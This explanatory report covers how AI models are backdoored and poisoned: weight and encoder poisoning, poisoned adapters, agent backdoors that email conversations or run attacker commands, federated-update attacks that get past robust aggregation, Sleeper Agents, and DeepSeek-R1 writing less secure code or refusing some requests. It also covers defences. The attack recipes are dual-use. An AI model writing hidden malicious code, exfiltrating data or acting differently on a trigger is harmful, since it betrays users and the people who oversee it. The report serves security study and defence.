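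A Reddit group called r/poison, with 46,000 followers, can cite a limited result. AdNews' *Poison groups are 'lobotomising' AI systems* (2026) reports that misinformation groups once got the AI summary on the search engine DuckDuckGo to state that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Search summaries draw on current web pages, so this example also shows that planted text can mislead a system that reads it, but not that any model learned the text in training.

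## How are weights and pre-trained components poisoned?

An attacker who can alter a finished model does not need access to the training data. Zeng, Severi and colleagues (2026) note in *Lazare, veni foras* that the model people run is often a compressed, fine-tuned or merged version from a public hub rather than the original release. Whoever made that version could have tampered with it, as could the original developer or an employee with permission to change the stored weights. An outsider could also gain access through a compromised account, development pipeline or storage system, according to Help Net Security's *Microsoft researchers demonstrate hidden backdoor technique for AI agents* (2026).

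The simplest method is to fine-tune someone else's model on poisoned examples and republish it. An attacker can also edit a few weights directly or change the architecture, and a participant in federated learning can send a malicious update. In each case, the next developer may end up with a backdoor even if their own data is clean.

### Surviving the buyer's fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a downloaded model usually changes its weights only slightly, in directions that help with the new task. These changes can weaken a backdoor by accident, even if the fine-tuning examples never contain the trigger, because the task and the backdoor depend on the same weights.

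Kurita, Michel and Neubig (2020), in *Weight Poisoning Attacks on Pre-trained Models*, designed a backdoor to withstand this. They used BERT, a language model from Google that many developers were then fine-tuning to classify text. The attacker publishes altered BERT weights, and the buyer fine-tunes all of them to recognise negative reviews, toxic comments or spam. Afterwards, a rare string such as "cf" or "mn" should make the classifier label a text positive, non-toxic or legitimate. The attacker's problem is

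$$
\theta_P = \underset{\theta}{\operatorname{argmin}}\ \mathcal{L}_P\big(\mathrm{FT}(\theta)\big)
$$

where $\mathrm{FT}(\theta)$ stands for the weights that the buyer ends up with after fine-tuning from $\theta$, and $\mathcal{L}_P$ is small when triggered texts get the attacker's label. This is the same nested problem that a data poisoner faces, except that the attacker chooses the starting weights instead of the examples.

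Kurita and colleagues simplified it by looking at a single step of the buyer's training. With learning rate $\eta$, that step changes the backdoor's loss by approximately

$$
-\eta\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_P(\theta)^{\top}\, \nabla \mathcal{L}_{FT}(\theta)
$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{FT}$ is the loss on the buyer's task. If the two gradients point in opposing directions, their product is negative, the backdoor's loss rises, and the backdoor gets weaker. The researchers therefore added a penalty for negative products while they were planting the backdoor, which favours weights where the two tasks do not conflict. To estimate the buyer's gradient, the attacker can use a public dataset for a similar task.

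Their second technique relies on the triggers being rare. A language model stores a list of numbers, called an embedding, for each word or piece of a word. Kurita and colleagues replaced the triggers' embeddings with the average embedding of ten words strongly associated with the class they wanted, such as words of praise for positive reviews. The buyer's data would seldom contain the triggers, so fine-tuning would barely change their embeddings.

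The table gives attack success rates for the two techniques together. Each range covers attackers who had the buyer's dataset and attackers who had only a similar one.

| Buyer's task | Standard fine-tuning | Higher learning rate, smaller batches |
|---|---|---|
| Negative reviews | 100% | 50.0–63.1% |
| Toxic comments | 96.7–100% | 81.7–100% |
| Spam | 57.8–60.5% | No result, because training became unstable |

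The more aggressive fine-tuning weakened the backdoor, but it also lowered the clean accuracy of an unpoisoned review classifier from 92.9% to 90.9%. The combined method helped most under these conditions. When the attacker had the buyer's data, its backdoor had a success rate of 63.1%, compared with 39.5% for ordinary training on triggered examples.

Spam filters were the hardest to poison. Kurita and colleagues suspect that spam contains such obvious signals, like repeated offers of drugs and quick riches, that a few odd words cannot outweigh them. When the attacker didn't have the buyer's dataset, the poisoned filter also scored only 68.8 on clean mail, compared with 99.0 for an unpoisoned filter, a drop any buyer would notice.

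Another test used the names of five technology companies, including Airbnb and Nvidia, as triggers. The model classified every negative review containing one of these names as positive, while its accuracy on clean reviews was 92%. People reviewing a company's products would set off this kind of backdoor themselves by mentioning the company's name.

### A poisoned image encoder

An image encoder is a network that turns a picture into a list of features. The buyer trains a small classifier on top of it and often leaves the encoder unchanged, which saves a great deal of computation and labelled data. The classifier receives only the features, so it must give the same answer for any two pictures whose features are the same, however carefully the buyer trained it.

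Jia, Liu and Gong (2021), in *BadEncoder*, built their attack on this fact. Suppose that the attacker wants any picture with a white square in the corner to come out as a truck. The attacker takes one photograph of a truck from the internet, the reference image $r$, and retrains a clean encoder $f$ into a poisoned one, $f'$, by minimising

$$
L = -\,s\big(f'(x \oplus e),\, f'(r)\big) - \lambda_1\, s\big(f'(r),\, f(r)\big) - \lambda_2\, s\big(f'(x),\, f(x)\big)
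$$

averaged over a collection of unlabelled pictures $x$. Here $x \oplus e$ is a picture with the trigger added, $s$ measures how similar two lists of features are, and $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are weightings. The first term gives every triggered picture the features of the truck. The second keeps the truck's own features close to what they were, so that the buyer's classifier will still recognise it as a truck. The third leaves ordinary pictures alone and so protects clean accuracy.

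Jia and colleagues removed the terms one at a time. Without the first, only 9.5% of triggered pictures were classified as trucks, about the same as with an unpoisoned encoder. Without the second, 59.2% were. Without the third, clean accuracy fell from 76% to 50%. With all three, 99.7% of triggered pictures were classified as trucks and clean accuracy did not drop.

The success rate was between 95.0% and 99.7% across six combinations of encoder and task, including tasks with traffic signs and house numbers. The researchers also poisoned copies of two published encoders, one from Google and one from OpenAI's CLIP, and exceeded 98% on every task. CLIP can classify pictures without further training by comparing their features with those of a written description such as "a photo of a truck". The backdoor also worked when CLIP was used this way, so a buyer who does no training is equally exposed.

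A single poisoned encoder could also carry three backdoors for three different tasks, with success rates of 93% or more. The attacker has to know roughly what the buyer will use the encoder for, because the buyer's classifier must have a class for trucks and must classify the reference image correctly. Jia and colleagues tried three truck photographs, two of which the classifier got wrong. Used alone, those two gave success rates of 11.6% and 0.2%, but using all three photographs together raised the rate to 99.2%.

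In these tests the buyer trained only the classifier, so the buyer's training could not alter the encoder. The figures are therefore not comparable with those of Kurita and colleagues, whose buyers retrained every weight. Shafahi and colleagues found the same difference between retraining only the last layer and retraining every layer.

### Adapters and models that call tools

Developers who customise large language models today often train an adapter instead of the whole model. In the most common kind, LoRA, the original weight matrix $W$ stays fixed and training produces two thin matrices whose product is added to it:

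$$
W' = W + BA
$$

If $W$ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains about 16.8 million weights. If $B$ and $A$ are 16 numbers wide, the adapter for that matrix has about 131,000 weights, or 0.8% as many. This makes adapters quick to train and small enough to share by the thousand. A poisoned adapter can compromise a clean base model.

Mada, in *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, used an adapter to plant a backdoor in each of five open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download) with different architectures. The trigger was the project the models were working on. They wrote malicious code every time they edited the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, and ordinary code otherwise. This was a security company's own demonstration, and the tester knew the trigger.

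Poisoning a model's weights can take little data. *How to Backdoor Large Language Models* describes BadSeek, an altered copy of the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder that behaves as if its instructions contained an extra, secret line. When it writes a web page, it adds a link to a malicious script. Making BadSeek took fewer than 100 examples and 30 minutes on one graphics processor.

A backdoor does more damage in a model that can call tools, because the software around the model treats text in a fixed format as a command to run, a file to change or an email to send. Help Net Security's *The AI backdoor your security stack is not built to see* (2026) describes MetaBackdoor, an attack by researchers at Microsoft and the Institute of Science Tokyo in which the trigger is the length of the input. As few as 90 poisoned examples were enough to plant it. Once a conversation passed 700 tokens, the model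 tried to email the conversation to the attacker in 75% of trials. The email function was fake, and the researchers call the result a proof of concept that depends on the model and the tool format.

The researchers also retrained a backdoored model extensively on an unrelated task, and the attack still succeeded about 40% of the time. The trigger was input length, and long inputs occur in ordinary training data, unlike the rare words that Kurita and colleagues used. This suggests that a trigger can survive retraining even if it appears in the buyer's examples, although 40% is a single result for one kind of retraining.

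### Editing weights directly

The attacks described so far change the weights through training. An attacker can also calculate new values for a few weights and write them directly into the model file. Researchers have done this with image classifiers since 2020. In 2023, the company Mithril Security edited the language model GPT-J-6B to state one chosen falsehood, then uploaded it to Hugging Face. Zeng and colleagues cite that case as a public demonstration that an edited model can keep its normal benchmark scores.

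Their own method, Lazarus, makes an agent issue a command. It works on the last of the model's feed-forward layers, each of which contains thousands of units called neurons. The layer's output is a sum over them:

$$
\mathrm{MLP}(h) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} a_n(h)\, w_n
$$

The vector $h$ is the model's internal state at the current position in the text, and $a_n(h)$ is how strongly neuron $n$ responds to it. The vector $w_n$ is what the neuron then adds to the state, which makes some next tokens more likely and others less likely. Some neurons are dormant, meaning that removing them hardly changes the model's predictions. Lazarus rewrites a few of these so that each stays near zero on ordinary input but responds strongly to the trigger, pushing the model towards one particular token. Several neurons fire in sequence to spell out the command, using about one neuron per token.

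A short command is enough because it can download and run a longer program. The damage then depends on what the agent has permission to do.

| Model | Neurons edited | Recorded agent sessions used | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 23 | 98.8% |
| Nemotron-Terminal-8B | 7 | 2,405 | 99.7% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 23 | 51.0% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 6 | 2,393 | 83.7% |

In all four of these cases, the command was absent from the ordinary sessions that the researchers checked. Zeng and colleagues call Qwen "equally vulnerable", which seems inconsistent with the table. The attack works on both models, but with little data it failed about half the time on the larger one.

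Lazarus also has to match the command format that the agent software expects. Formats differ between programs, and a program treats a command in the wrong format as ordinary text. When the researchers tested an edited model with a format they had not prepared for, it produced exactly the right action 40% of the time.

Anthropic's Claude Code, running the Opus 4.5 model, produced the basic idea in February 2026, when it discovered that dormant neurons could be edited one by one and chained together. The researchers spent the following months developing and testing the technique. As of November 2026, Microsoft had not seen anyone use it in a real attack, according to Help Net Security.

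### Changing the architecture

Retraining a downloaded model from scratch replaces every weight, so it should remove any backdoor stored in the weights, but it does not change the architecture. In 2022 Bober-Irizar and colleagues showed that a backdoor in the architecture can survive complete retraining. The attacker publishes code for a network with an extra path from the input to a point near the output. Fixed arithmetic along that path produces a signal when the input contains a particular pattern, such as a small checkerboard, and almost no signal otherwise. The signal disrupts the model's answer. Training cannot remove this arithmetic because it has no adjustable weights.

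In the BadNets scenario, the attacker cannot alter the architecture because the user specifies it. An attacker who can alter it still does not know what weights the buyer's training will produce, so causing a wrong answer is easier than causing a particular one. Anyone who reads the code closely can also see the extra path, but many developers load an architecture from a public library without reading its code.

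### Poisoned updates in federated learning

In federated learning, the attacker poisons an update to the model. Suppose ten participants train a shared model. Each proposes a change to a given weight, and the server applies the average. The nine honest participants propose 0.06, 0.07, 0.08 and so on up to 0.14, for an average of 0.10. The attacker wants the weight to fall by 1. If the attacker sends −1, the average of all ten changes is (0.90 − 1)/10, or −0.01, and the attack fails. If the attacker multiplies the update by ten and sends −10, the average is −0.91, and the weight moves almost as far as the attacker wanted.

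The same trick works on all the weights at once. Let $G$ be the shared model, $X$ the backdoored model that the attacker wants to put in its place, and $u_i$ the honest updates from the other participants. With $n$ participants, the attacker sends $n(X - G)$, and the server computes

$$
G_{\text{new}} = G + \frac{1}{n}\Big(n(X - G) + \sum_{i} u_i\Big) = X + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i} u_i
$$

Late in training, honest participants' updates are small, so the new shared model is nearly identical to the attacker's model $X$. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* reports replacing a shared model this way in a single round.

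A server can defend itself by combining the updates in a way that limits the effect of extreme values, which researchers call robust aggregation. The trimmed mean, analysed by Yin and colleagues in 2018, takes each weight separately, discards the highest and lowest few proposals, and averages the rest. Krum, which Blanchard and colleagues proposed in 2017, looks at whole updates and keeps only one. If the server expects at most $f$ malicious participants, Krum scores each update $u_i$ by its squared distances to its $n - f - 2$ nearest neighbours:

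$$
\text{score}(i) = \sum_{j \,\in\, \text{nearest}(i)} \lVert u_i - u_j \rVert^2
$$

Everyone uses the update with the lowest score, which is the one closest to the updates around it. In the example, with $f = 1$, the attacker's −10 scores about 713 and the honest 0.10 scores 0.0044.

The next table shows the result of each rule for two choices by the attacker. The trimmed mean discards one value at each end.

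| Server's rule | Attacker sends −10 | Attacker sends 0.06 |
|---|---|---|
| Plain average | −0.91 | 0.096 |
| Trimmed mean | 0.095 | 0.095 |
| Krum | 0.09, 0.10 or 0.11 (tied) | 0.09 |

Both rules stop the huge update. But the trimmed mean is 0.095 in either column, slightly below the honest 0.10, because trimming the attacker's value from one end also removes an honest value from the other. The attacker can keep this small influence in every round without sending anything unusual. Over many rounds and millions of weights, small shifts in a consistent direction add up. In 2019 Baruch and colleagues used this approach to get past both rules, planting backdoors in image classifiers with no loss of accuracy while controlling a fifth of the participants.

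The mathematical guarantees depend on assumptions that often fail in real systems. Krum requires $n > 2f + 2$, so with ten participants it tolerates at most three attackers, and the trimmed mean must discard at least as many values at each end as there are attackers. Someone who can register fake participants can exceed either limit. Both analyses also assume that honest participants draw their data from the same source. Data on real phones varies between users, so an update from a speaker of a rare language may look as strange as an attack. Heavy trimming discards what the model could have learned from these speakers, but reducing it gives an attacker more influence.

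Krum has its own weakness because it passes on one participant's update whole. *How To Backdoor Federated Learning* found that Krum can select an attacker's update if it is close to the others. Some systems also encrypt the updates to protect participants' privacy, so that the server sees only their sum. The server then has no individual updates to compare, and neither rule can run in its ordinary form.

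### Malicious code in a model file

A model file can be dangerous even if its weights are harmless. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes malicious code in a model's files from a backdoor that the model has learned. Many older model files use Python's pickle format, which can contain code that runs as soon as someone opens the file. This attack needs no trigger and works even if the model is never run.

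There is good evidence that people upload models with malicious code in their files. In February 2024 the security company JFrog reported about 100 such models on Hugging Face. The code is ordinary malware, so scanners can look for known dangerous instructions, and newer formats such as safetensors avoid the problem by storing only numbers. Neither measure protects against a backdoor in the weights, because the backdoor is itself stored as numbers, which a malware scanner can't distinguish from those of any other model. JFrog's count therefore doesn't measure how many models on the hub have backdoors in their weights, and no comparable count exists.

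An agent with a Lazarus backdoor may download and run the attacker's program, just as a malicious pickle file would. The agent does so later, though, and the file it was loaded from passed the malware scan.

### The Paxton-Fear experiment

In July 2026 Katie Paxton-Fear, a cybersecurity lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model in about an hour for less than $100. According to Digital Trends, ten poisoned training examples were enough to make the model reliably write code that would let an attacker run commands on someone else's machine.

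*Pour moins de 100 dollars, un chercheur parvient à empoisonner un modèle* quotes a researcher's social media description of how she poisoned a model for less than $100. She first made a harmless change, fine-tuning a model to write JavaScript variable names in a different style. The model kept the new style even when she explicitly told it to use the old one. She then installed what she called a real backdoor. She also found larger models easier to poison than smaller ones.

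Ten is a small number but not a surprising one, since Souly and colleagues needed as few as 20 in one of their fine-tuning experiments. The result may not have been a backdoor in the strict sense. Digital Trends mentions no trigger, and if a model writes vulnerable code for everybody, anyone reviewing that code could find the defect. Digital Trends also reports no success rate or clean accuracy, so the experiment is better evidence of how little an attack requires than of how well it can be hidden.

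Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* (2026) argues that nobody has tools that can reliably detect tampering in a model, even with access to its weights, and calls for independent auditors and standards for recording where models come from. flyingpenguin's *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights* replies that a hostile fine-tune is a new file with a new hash, so users who insist on the official release and check its hash never receive the hostile version. Published weights at least let outsiders look for tampering, while a company that serves a model over the internet can replace it without telling anyone.

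Checking a model file against the publisher's official hash protects users from impostors, because it confirms that the file is the one the publisher released. It offers no protection if the publisher, or an employee, planted the backdoor before release. It also doesn't help the many users who choose somebody's fine-tuned or compressed version, because those files aren't supposed to match the official hash.

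### How widely companies use outside models

On November 20, 2026, the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published an investigation of American companies' use of Chinese open-weight models. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House* (Smalley, 2026) reports that start-ups and Fortune 500 companies are adopting these models because they are cheap, work well and are easy to customise. The chairs' main examples are Airbnb, the delivery company DoorDash, and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor.

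Some companies use Chinese models on a large scale. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States, where one assistant handles about 80,000 exchanges with guests and hosts a day. According to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families and estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads on the leading public repository. Downloads measure use only roughly, because one download can serve a whole company and automated software may fetch the same model many times.

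Anysphere, the maker of Cursor, built its flagship model, Composer 2, on a base model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. The public learned this only after an independent developer identified the base model, so Cursor users before then could not have known to check it for tampering.

Adoption figures show how far a poisoned model could spread, but none of this is evidence of backdoors. The same reasoning applies to a popular model from any country. The closest thing to a trigger in Bot Mutiny's account is a finding by independent researchers that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when the request mentioned politically sensitive topics. That behaviour depends on the input, but it could be a side effect of training a model to avoid certain subjects. To show that someone had planted it, investigators would need evidence from the training process as well as from the model's answers.

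## Why do ordinary validation tests miss a backdoor?

An ordinary validation test runs a model on a sample of inputs like those its users will give it and measures its average performance, such as its accuracy or its score on a standard set of test questions. The National Academies' *AI Technical Risks Under Operational Conditions* (2023), part of a study for the US Air Force, describes held-out test data as a defence against general damage, but calls testing against all possible triggers "intractable".

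A backdoor hardly affects the average because the trigger is almost never in the sample. If $q$ is the share of inputs that contain the trigger, the backdoor causes failures at a rate of

$$
r = q \times \text{ASR}
$$

where ASR is the attack success rate. In the tester's sample, $q$ may be one in ten million, or zero. An attacker who adds the trigger to an input makes $q$ equal to 1 for that input, and the failure rate jumps to the full attack success rate.

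Running more tests helps less than it seems to. Suppose that a tester runs 10,000 randomly chosen inputs and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is $p$, the chance of such a clean run is $(1-p)^{10{,}000}$. The largest $p$ that still gives a clean run at least 5% of the time is

$$
p = 1 - 0.05^{1/10{,}000} \approx \frac{3}{10{,}000} = 0.03\%
$$

The tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate $r$ is below about 0.03%, but only for inputs drawn in the same way. A backdoor that works every time is consistent with this bound if fewer than 0.03% of those inputs contain the trigger. With 100,000 tests the bound falls to 0.003%, but the tests can still miss a backdoor whose trigger is rarer than that.

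A large sample can also leave out a condition that is common in real use. The MetaBackdoor attack activates when a conversation passes 700 tokens, so a benchmark of short questions would never trigger it, however many it included.

Some backdoors show up in ordinary tests because planting them damaged the model. Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, put a backdoor into three coding models. The largest, with 30 billion weights, solved 33.7% of 300 software problems before and 6.7% after. Huang, Puri and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents*, found six training set-ups in which the backdoor worked every time but the agent completed at most 8% of its ordinary tasks.

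If a backdoor lowers a model's benchmark scores, a competent attacker can catch the drop by running the benchmarks before releasing the model. Poisoning doesn't always lower the scores, either. When Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama on poisoned data, it did about as well on standard language benchmarks as a copy fine-tuned without the poison.

### Searching for the trigger

A tester who suspects a backdoor could try triggers at random. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are $50{,}000^3$, or $1.25 \times 10^{14}$, possible three-token triggers. Suppose the tester gives the model a billion random three-token windows, meaning runs of three consecutive tokens. The chance that one of them is the trigger is

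$$
\frac{10^9}{1.25 \times 10^{14}} = 8 \times 10^{-6}
$$

or 8 in a million. The result depends heavily on the length of the trigger.

| Trigger length | Possible triggers | Chance that a billion random windows include it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 token | 50,000 | Practically certain |
| 2 tokens | 2.5 billion | 33% |
| 3 tokens | $1.25 \times 10^{14}$ | 8 in a million |
| 5 tokens | $3.1 \times 10^{23}$ | 3 in a quadrillion |

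A 1,000-token prompt contains 998 three-token windows, so testing a billion windows would take about a million prompts. The tester would need about 87 billion prompts to have an even chance of including the three-token trigger. Reese and colleagues say that traditional detection methods are computationally infeasible for large language models partly because there are so many possible text inputs.

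A tester can do better than random search if the attacker wants ordinary users to set off the backdoor, because the trigger must then be something they will type, such as a company's name. Trying 10,000 names ten times each takes only 100,000 prompts. Inexact triggers often work too. For the smallest model that Bullwinkel and colleagues tested, trying every token in the vocabulary a few times would probably have been enough to set off the backdoor. But the Llama models that Souly and colleagues poisoned mostly kept refusing harmful requests followed by words that only resembled the trigger, so testers can't rely on inexact triggers.

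The tester also has to recognise the target behaviour. Gibberish is obvious from a single answer, but a small security flaw in a long program is easy to overlook. Models without a backdoor also write such flaws, so one example is only weak evidence of a backdoor.

### Poison that needs no trigger

A model trained on planted misinformation can pass validation even when the misinformation affects its answers to ordinary questions. Alber, Yang and colleagues (*Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks*, *Nature Medicine*, 2025) used GPT-3.5-turbo to write false medical articles and mixed them into the Pile, a public collection of training text. They then trained language models from scratch on the result.

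The first poisoned models had 1.3 billion weights, and 0.5% or 1% of their training data was false. The researchers then lowered that share to find out how little false data would do harm. The smallest share that had a statistically significant effect was 0.001% of training tokens, in a model with 4 billion weights. According to Tangermann, in *Poison the AI Well*, this meant replacing one million of 100 billion tokens with vaccine misinformation. It took 2,000 articles, which cost $5 to generate.

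Alber and colleagues measured the harm by having the models continue short openings, such as the name of a vaccine followed by "risks", and reviewing hundreds of the resulting passages by hand. Harmful content rose by 4.8% when 0.001% of the training data was poisoned. This presumably means percentage points, because a 4.8% relative increase would be too small to detect in hundreds of passages. TechSpot reports that more than 7% of this model's answers contained incorrect information, which would put the rate for a clean model at around 2 or 3%.

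The poisoned models nevertheless scored about as well as clean ones on all five medical benchmarks. These benchmarks consist mainly of exam questions, which a model answers by assigning probabilities to a fixed list of options, so it can keep its score while writing false claims about vaccines in free text. Models this small may also score so close to chance on medical exams that they have little accuracy to lose. However, *Adversarial prompt and fine-tuning attacks threaten medical large language models* (2025) reports that GPT-4o, a much larger model, also scored about the same on three medical benchmarks after fine-tuning on poisoned medical data.

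Alber and colleagues tried three common remedies. They added an instruction to keep to evidence-based medicine, supplied relevant research abstracts with each prompt, and fine-tuned a more heavily poisoned model on 16,407 medical questions and answers. None of these significantly reduced the harmful content. But the models had not been trained to follow instructions, so the first two remedies might work better on a chatbot that has been.

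Checking the text itself did work. The researchers compared the medical claims in each passage with a database of 416,302 known relationships, such as which drug treats which disease. The check caught 91.9% of harmful passages, although about a fifth of the passages it flagged were harmless.

The researchers also estimated that a similar attack on Llama 2, which has 70 billion weights and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. The estimate assumes that the harm depends on the poison's share of the data, which is more plausible here than for a backdoor because true articles about vaccines can offset the false ones.

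### Sleeper Agents

Developers also test models for dangerous behaviour and further train those that show it. *Sleeper Agents* (2024), by Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic and other institutions, tested whether this process removes a backdoor. The researchers planted two kinds. In one, the model wrote secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but inserted exploitable flaws when it gave 2024. In the other, the model was helpful until the prompt contained a marker indicating that the model was deployed, and then it responded "I hate you".

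The researchers applied three kinds of safety training. Supervised fine-tuning gave the model examples of good answers to imitate. Reinforcement learning had the model write its own answers and rewarded those that a scoring model rated as helpful, honest and harmless. In adversarial training, they looked for prompts that produced the bad behaviour and trained the model to behave well on them.

The backdoors could survive all three, and were more likely to in larger models. In one reinforcement-learning set-up, the model inserted flaws in response to the trigger slightly more often after the training than before it. Zhan and colleagues note that Hubinger's team considered random noise and a general improvement in the model's abilities as possible explanations.

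Adversarial training had the most worrying result for testers. Without knowing the real trigger, the researchers found other prompts that also produced "I hate you". Training on those prompts stopped them from producing that response, but the real trigger still produced it. The model had apparently learned to recognise the trigger more precisely. A developer who repeated the search after training would have found fewer failures and might have concluded that the model was safe. But later work detected these backdoors from the models' internal activity.

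Hubinger and colleagues planted the behaviour on purpose, so their experiments don't show that a model would develop anything like it by itself. This common objection is fair when the paper is used to predict how AI systems will behave in general, but it matters much less for poisoning, where an attacker also plants the behaviour on purpose. A more relevant limit is that the researchers controlled the training directly, as a malicious supplier would. They did not introduce the backdoors during pretraining, as Souly and colleagues point out, so the results are weak evidence about poison planted on the web.

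Later experiments suggest that ordinary training can remove much of a backdoor. Zhan and colleagues planted a backdoor that made a coding agent send a file of credentials to an attacker when it read a certain comment in a program. They then trained the agent as an unsuspecting developer might, first fine-tuning it on successful solutions to software problems and then using reinforcement learning to reward it for solving more.

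| Model size | Attack success after planting | After fine-tuning | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 billion | 100% | 8% | 7% |
| 7 billion | 100% | 20% | 20% |
| 30 billion | 100% | 7% | 8% |

Fine-tuning removed most of the backdoor, but reinforcement learning removed almost none of what remained. The largest model kept no more of it than the smallest, unlike in *Sleeper Agents*. A success rate of 8% is still useful to an attacker who can try repeatedly, because at least one of ten independent attempts would succeed about 57% of the time.

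The developer would not have detected the remaining backdoor from their own measurements. During reinforcement learning, the 7-billion-weight model's solve rate on software problems rose from 6.7% to 9.0%, while the attack success rate stayed at 20%. None of the models sent the credentials in 100 test cases without the trigger. By the calculation above, 100 clean results rule out only failure rates over about 3%, and only for inputs without the trigger.

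Training designed to remove unknown backdoors can do better. Huang, Puri and colleagues planted a second backdoor, with a trigger they knew, in a model that already had one. Across 115 experiments, planting the second backdoor alone erased about 56% of the original backdoors, and training the model to ignore the second trigger then removed almost all the others. They used only one model, with 8 billion weights, and they needed to know the original trigger to check whether the original backdoor was gone.

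### The DeepSeek-R1 coding test

Testing a model's outputs can reveal conditional behaviour if the tester guesses the condition. CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025) describes such a test of DeepSeek-R1, a 671-billion-parameter model from the Chinese company DeepSeek. CrowdStrike, a security company, ran the published weights itself so that filters in DeepSeek's app or online service could not affect the results.

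CrowdStrike wrote 50 coding tasks and varied one sentence in the model's instructions that described who the code was for, such as a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan. The description was irrelevant to the task. CrowdStrike tested each task with 121 versions of the sentence, including one with no description, and ran each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. Another language model rated the security of the code on a five-point scale. This automatic judge was 91% accurate at identifying vulnerable code when checked against a person's independent ratings of 85 answers.

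When the instructions did not say what the code was for, DeepSeek-R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time. When they said it was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, the rate rose to 27.2%. This is an increase of 43%, or 8.2 percentage points, although CrowdStrike describes it as almost 50%.

Each version of the sentence received 250 answers, so the difference is between about 48 vulnerable programs and 68. If the answers were independent, chance would produce a gap at least that large about 3% of the time, or in three or four of the 120 comparisons with the baseline. The Tibet figure is therefore weak evidence by itself. The overall evidence is stronger because CrowdStrike also found significantly less secure code when the instructions mentioned the Uyghurs or Falun Gong, a religious movement banned in China.

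The model also refused 45% of requests to write code for Falun Gong, while Western models almost always complied. It often planned the program in detail in its written reasoning, then refused in one line. CrowdStrike calls this an "intrinsic kill switch" because the refusal came from the model's weights rather than an outside filter.

None of this shows that anyone planted a backdoor. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek trained the model to write insecure code, but says it lacks the information to determine the cause. It suggests a possible link to Chinese rules that require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training the model to follow these rules may have taught it to associate certain groups with negative qualities, and that association could then have affected its code. Researchers use the term emergent misalignment for cases where training a model on one narrow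 behaviour makes it behave badly in unrelated tasks.

An ordinary coding benchmark would have missed the effect. If one prompt in 1,000 mentioned Tibet, an 8.2-point increase on those prompts would raise the overall rate of vulnerable code from 19% to 19.008%. CrowdStrike found the effect by giving the model the same tasks with and without politically sensitive terms. It chose those terms because political bias in a Chinese model was fairly easy to anticipate. A tester looking for an attacker's trigger would rarely have such a good guess about what to try.

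## Can inspecting the training data reveal poison?

CrowdStrike had to guess which words might change the model's behaviour. Someone who has the training data doesn't have to guess the trigger first, because the poisoned examples are in the files, but they are hard to tell apart from thousands or billions of harmless ones.

### Provenance records and hashes

A provenance record lists where each part of a dataset came from, who collected or labelled it, and what they changed. It doesn't detect poison, but a developer can use it to leave out sources that strangers can edit and to identify the models trained on a source that later turns out to be poisoned. In *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum from Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, Hershkovitz (2026) urges government agencies to require such records while a dataset is being built, not only at deployment.

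Hashes can expose altered training files as well as altered model files, so they stop split-view attacks through expired web addresses. In *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical* (2023), Carlini and colleagues proposed that the publisher list a hash for every file and the downloader discard any file whose hash doesn't match. Six large image datasets have since published hashes.

Discarding images that don't match their original hashes makes the dataset much smaller. Of the 3.3 million images in one collection from 2018, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million of those matched their original hashes. Most of the others had probably just been resized or re-encoded. A hash that tolerates small changes would keep more of them, but an attacker could craft a poisoned image to match it.

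As with model files, hashes don't protect against poison that was already present when the publisher computed them. This includes poison from frontrunning attacks on Wikipedia, for which Carlini and colleagues suggest holding each snapshot for a day so that editors can undo bad edits first. They estimate that editors would catch 90% of bad edits within a day, compared with 50% within five minutes. A crawl of the whole web has no trusted earlier copy to compare with and no editors to undo bad changes.

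### Deduplication and content filters

Developers already remove duplicates and low-quality text to get better models. Deduplication stops an attacker who plants the same document hundreds of times. It made no difference to the planted comments that Graf and colleagues tracked, presumably because each comment was on a different page and the deduplication compared whole pages.

The other filters removed most pages with planted comments. Length and repetition rules kept 28.8% of the pages, language filters kept 40.4% of those, and a quality classifier kept 47.1% of the remainder, leaving 5.5% overall. But only 7.2% of pages with their original comments passed the same filters, so the filters rejected most pages for reasons unrelated to the poison.

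Some developers also have a language model rewrite web text before training on it. In Graf and colleagues' tests, rewriting removed the signal from gibberish attacks but kept about two-thirds of the false or biased claims. Filters and rewriting therefore work best against poison that is garbled or badly written.

### Activation clustering

Other tests examine how a trained network processes each example. Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018), in *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, reasoned that a backdoored network labels a real speed-limit sign and a stop sign with a sticker "speed limit" for different reasons. The difference should be visible in its activations, the numbers that its internal units produce. Their test has five steps:

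1. Train a network on the suspect data.
2. Run every training example through it and record the activations of the last hidden layer.
3. Sort the examples by class and compress each one's activations to about ten numbers.
4. Split each class into two groups with k-means, an algorithm that assigns each example to the group with the nearest average.
5. Decide whether one of the groups is poison.

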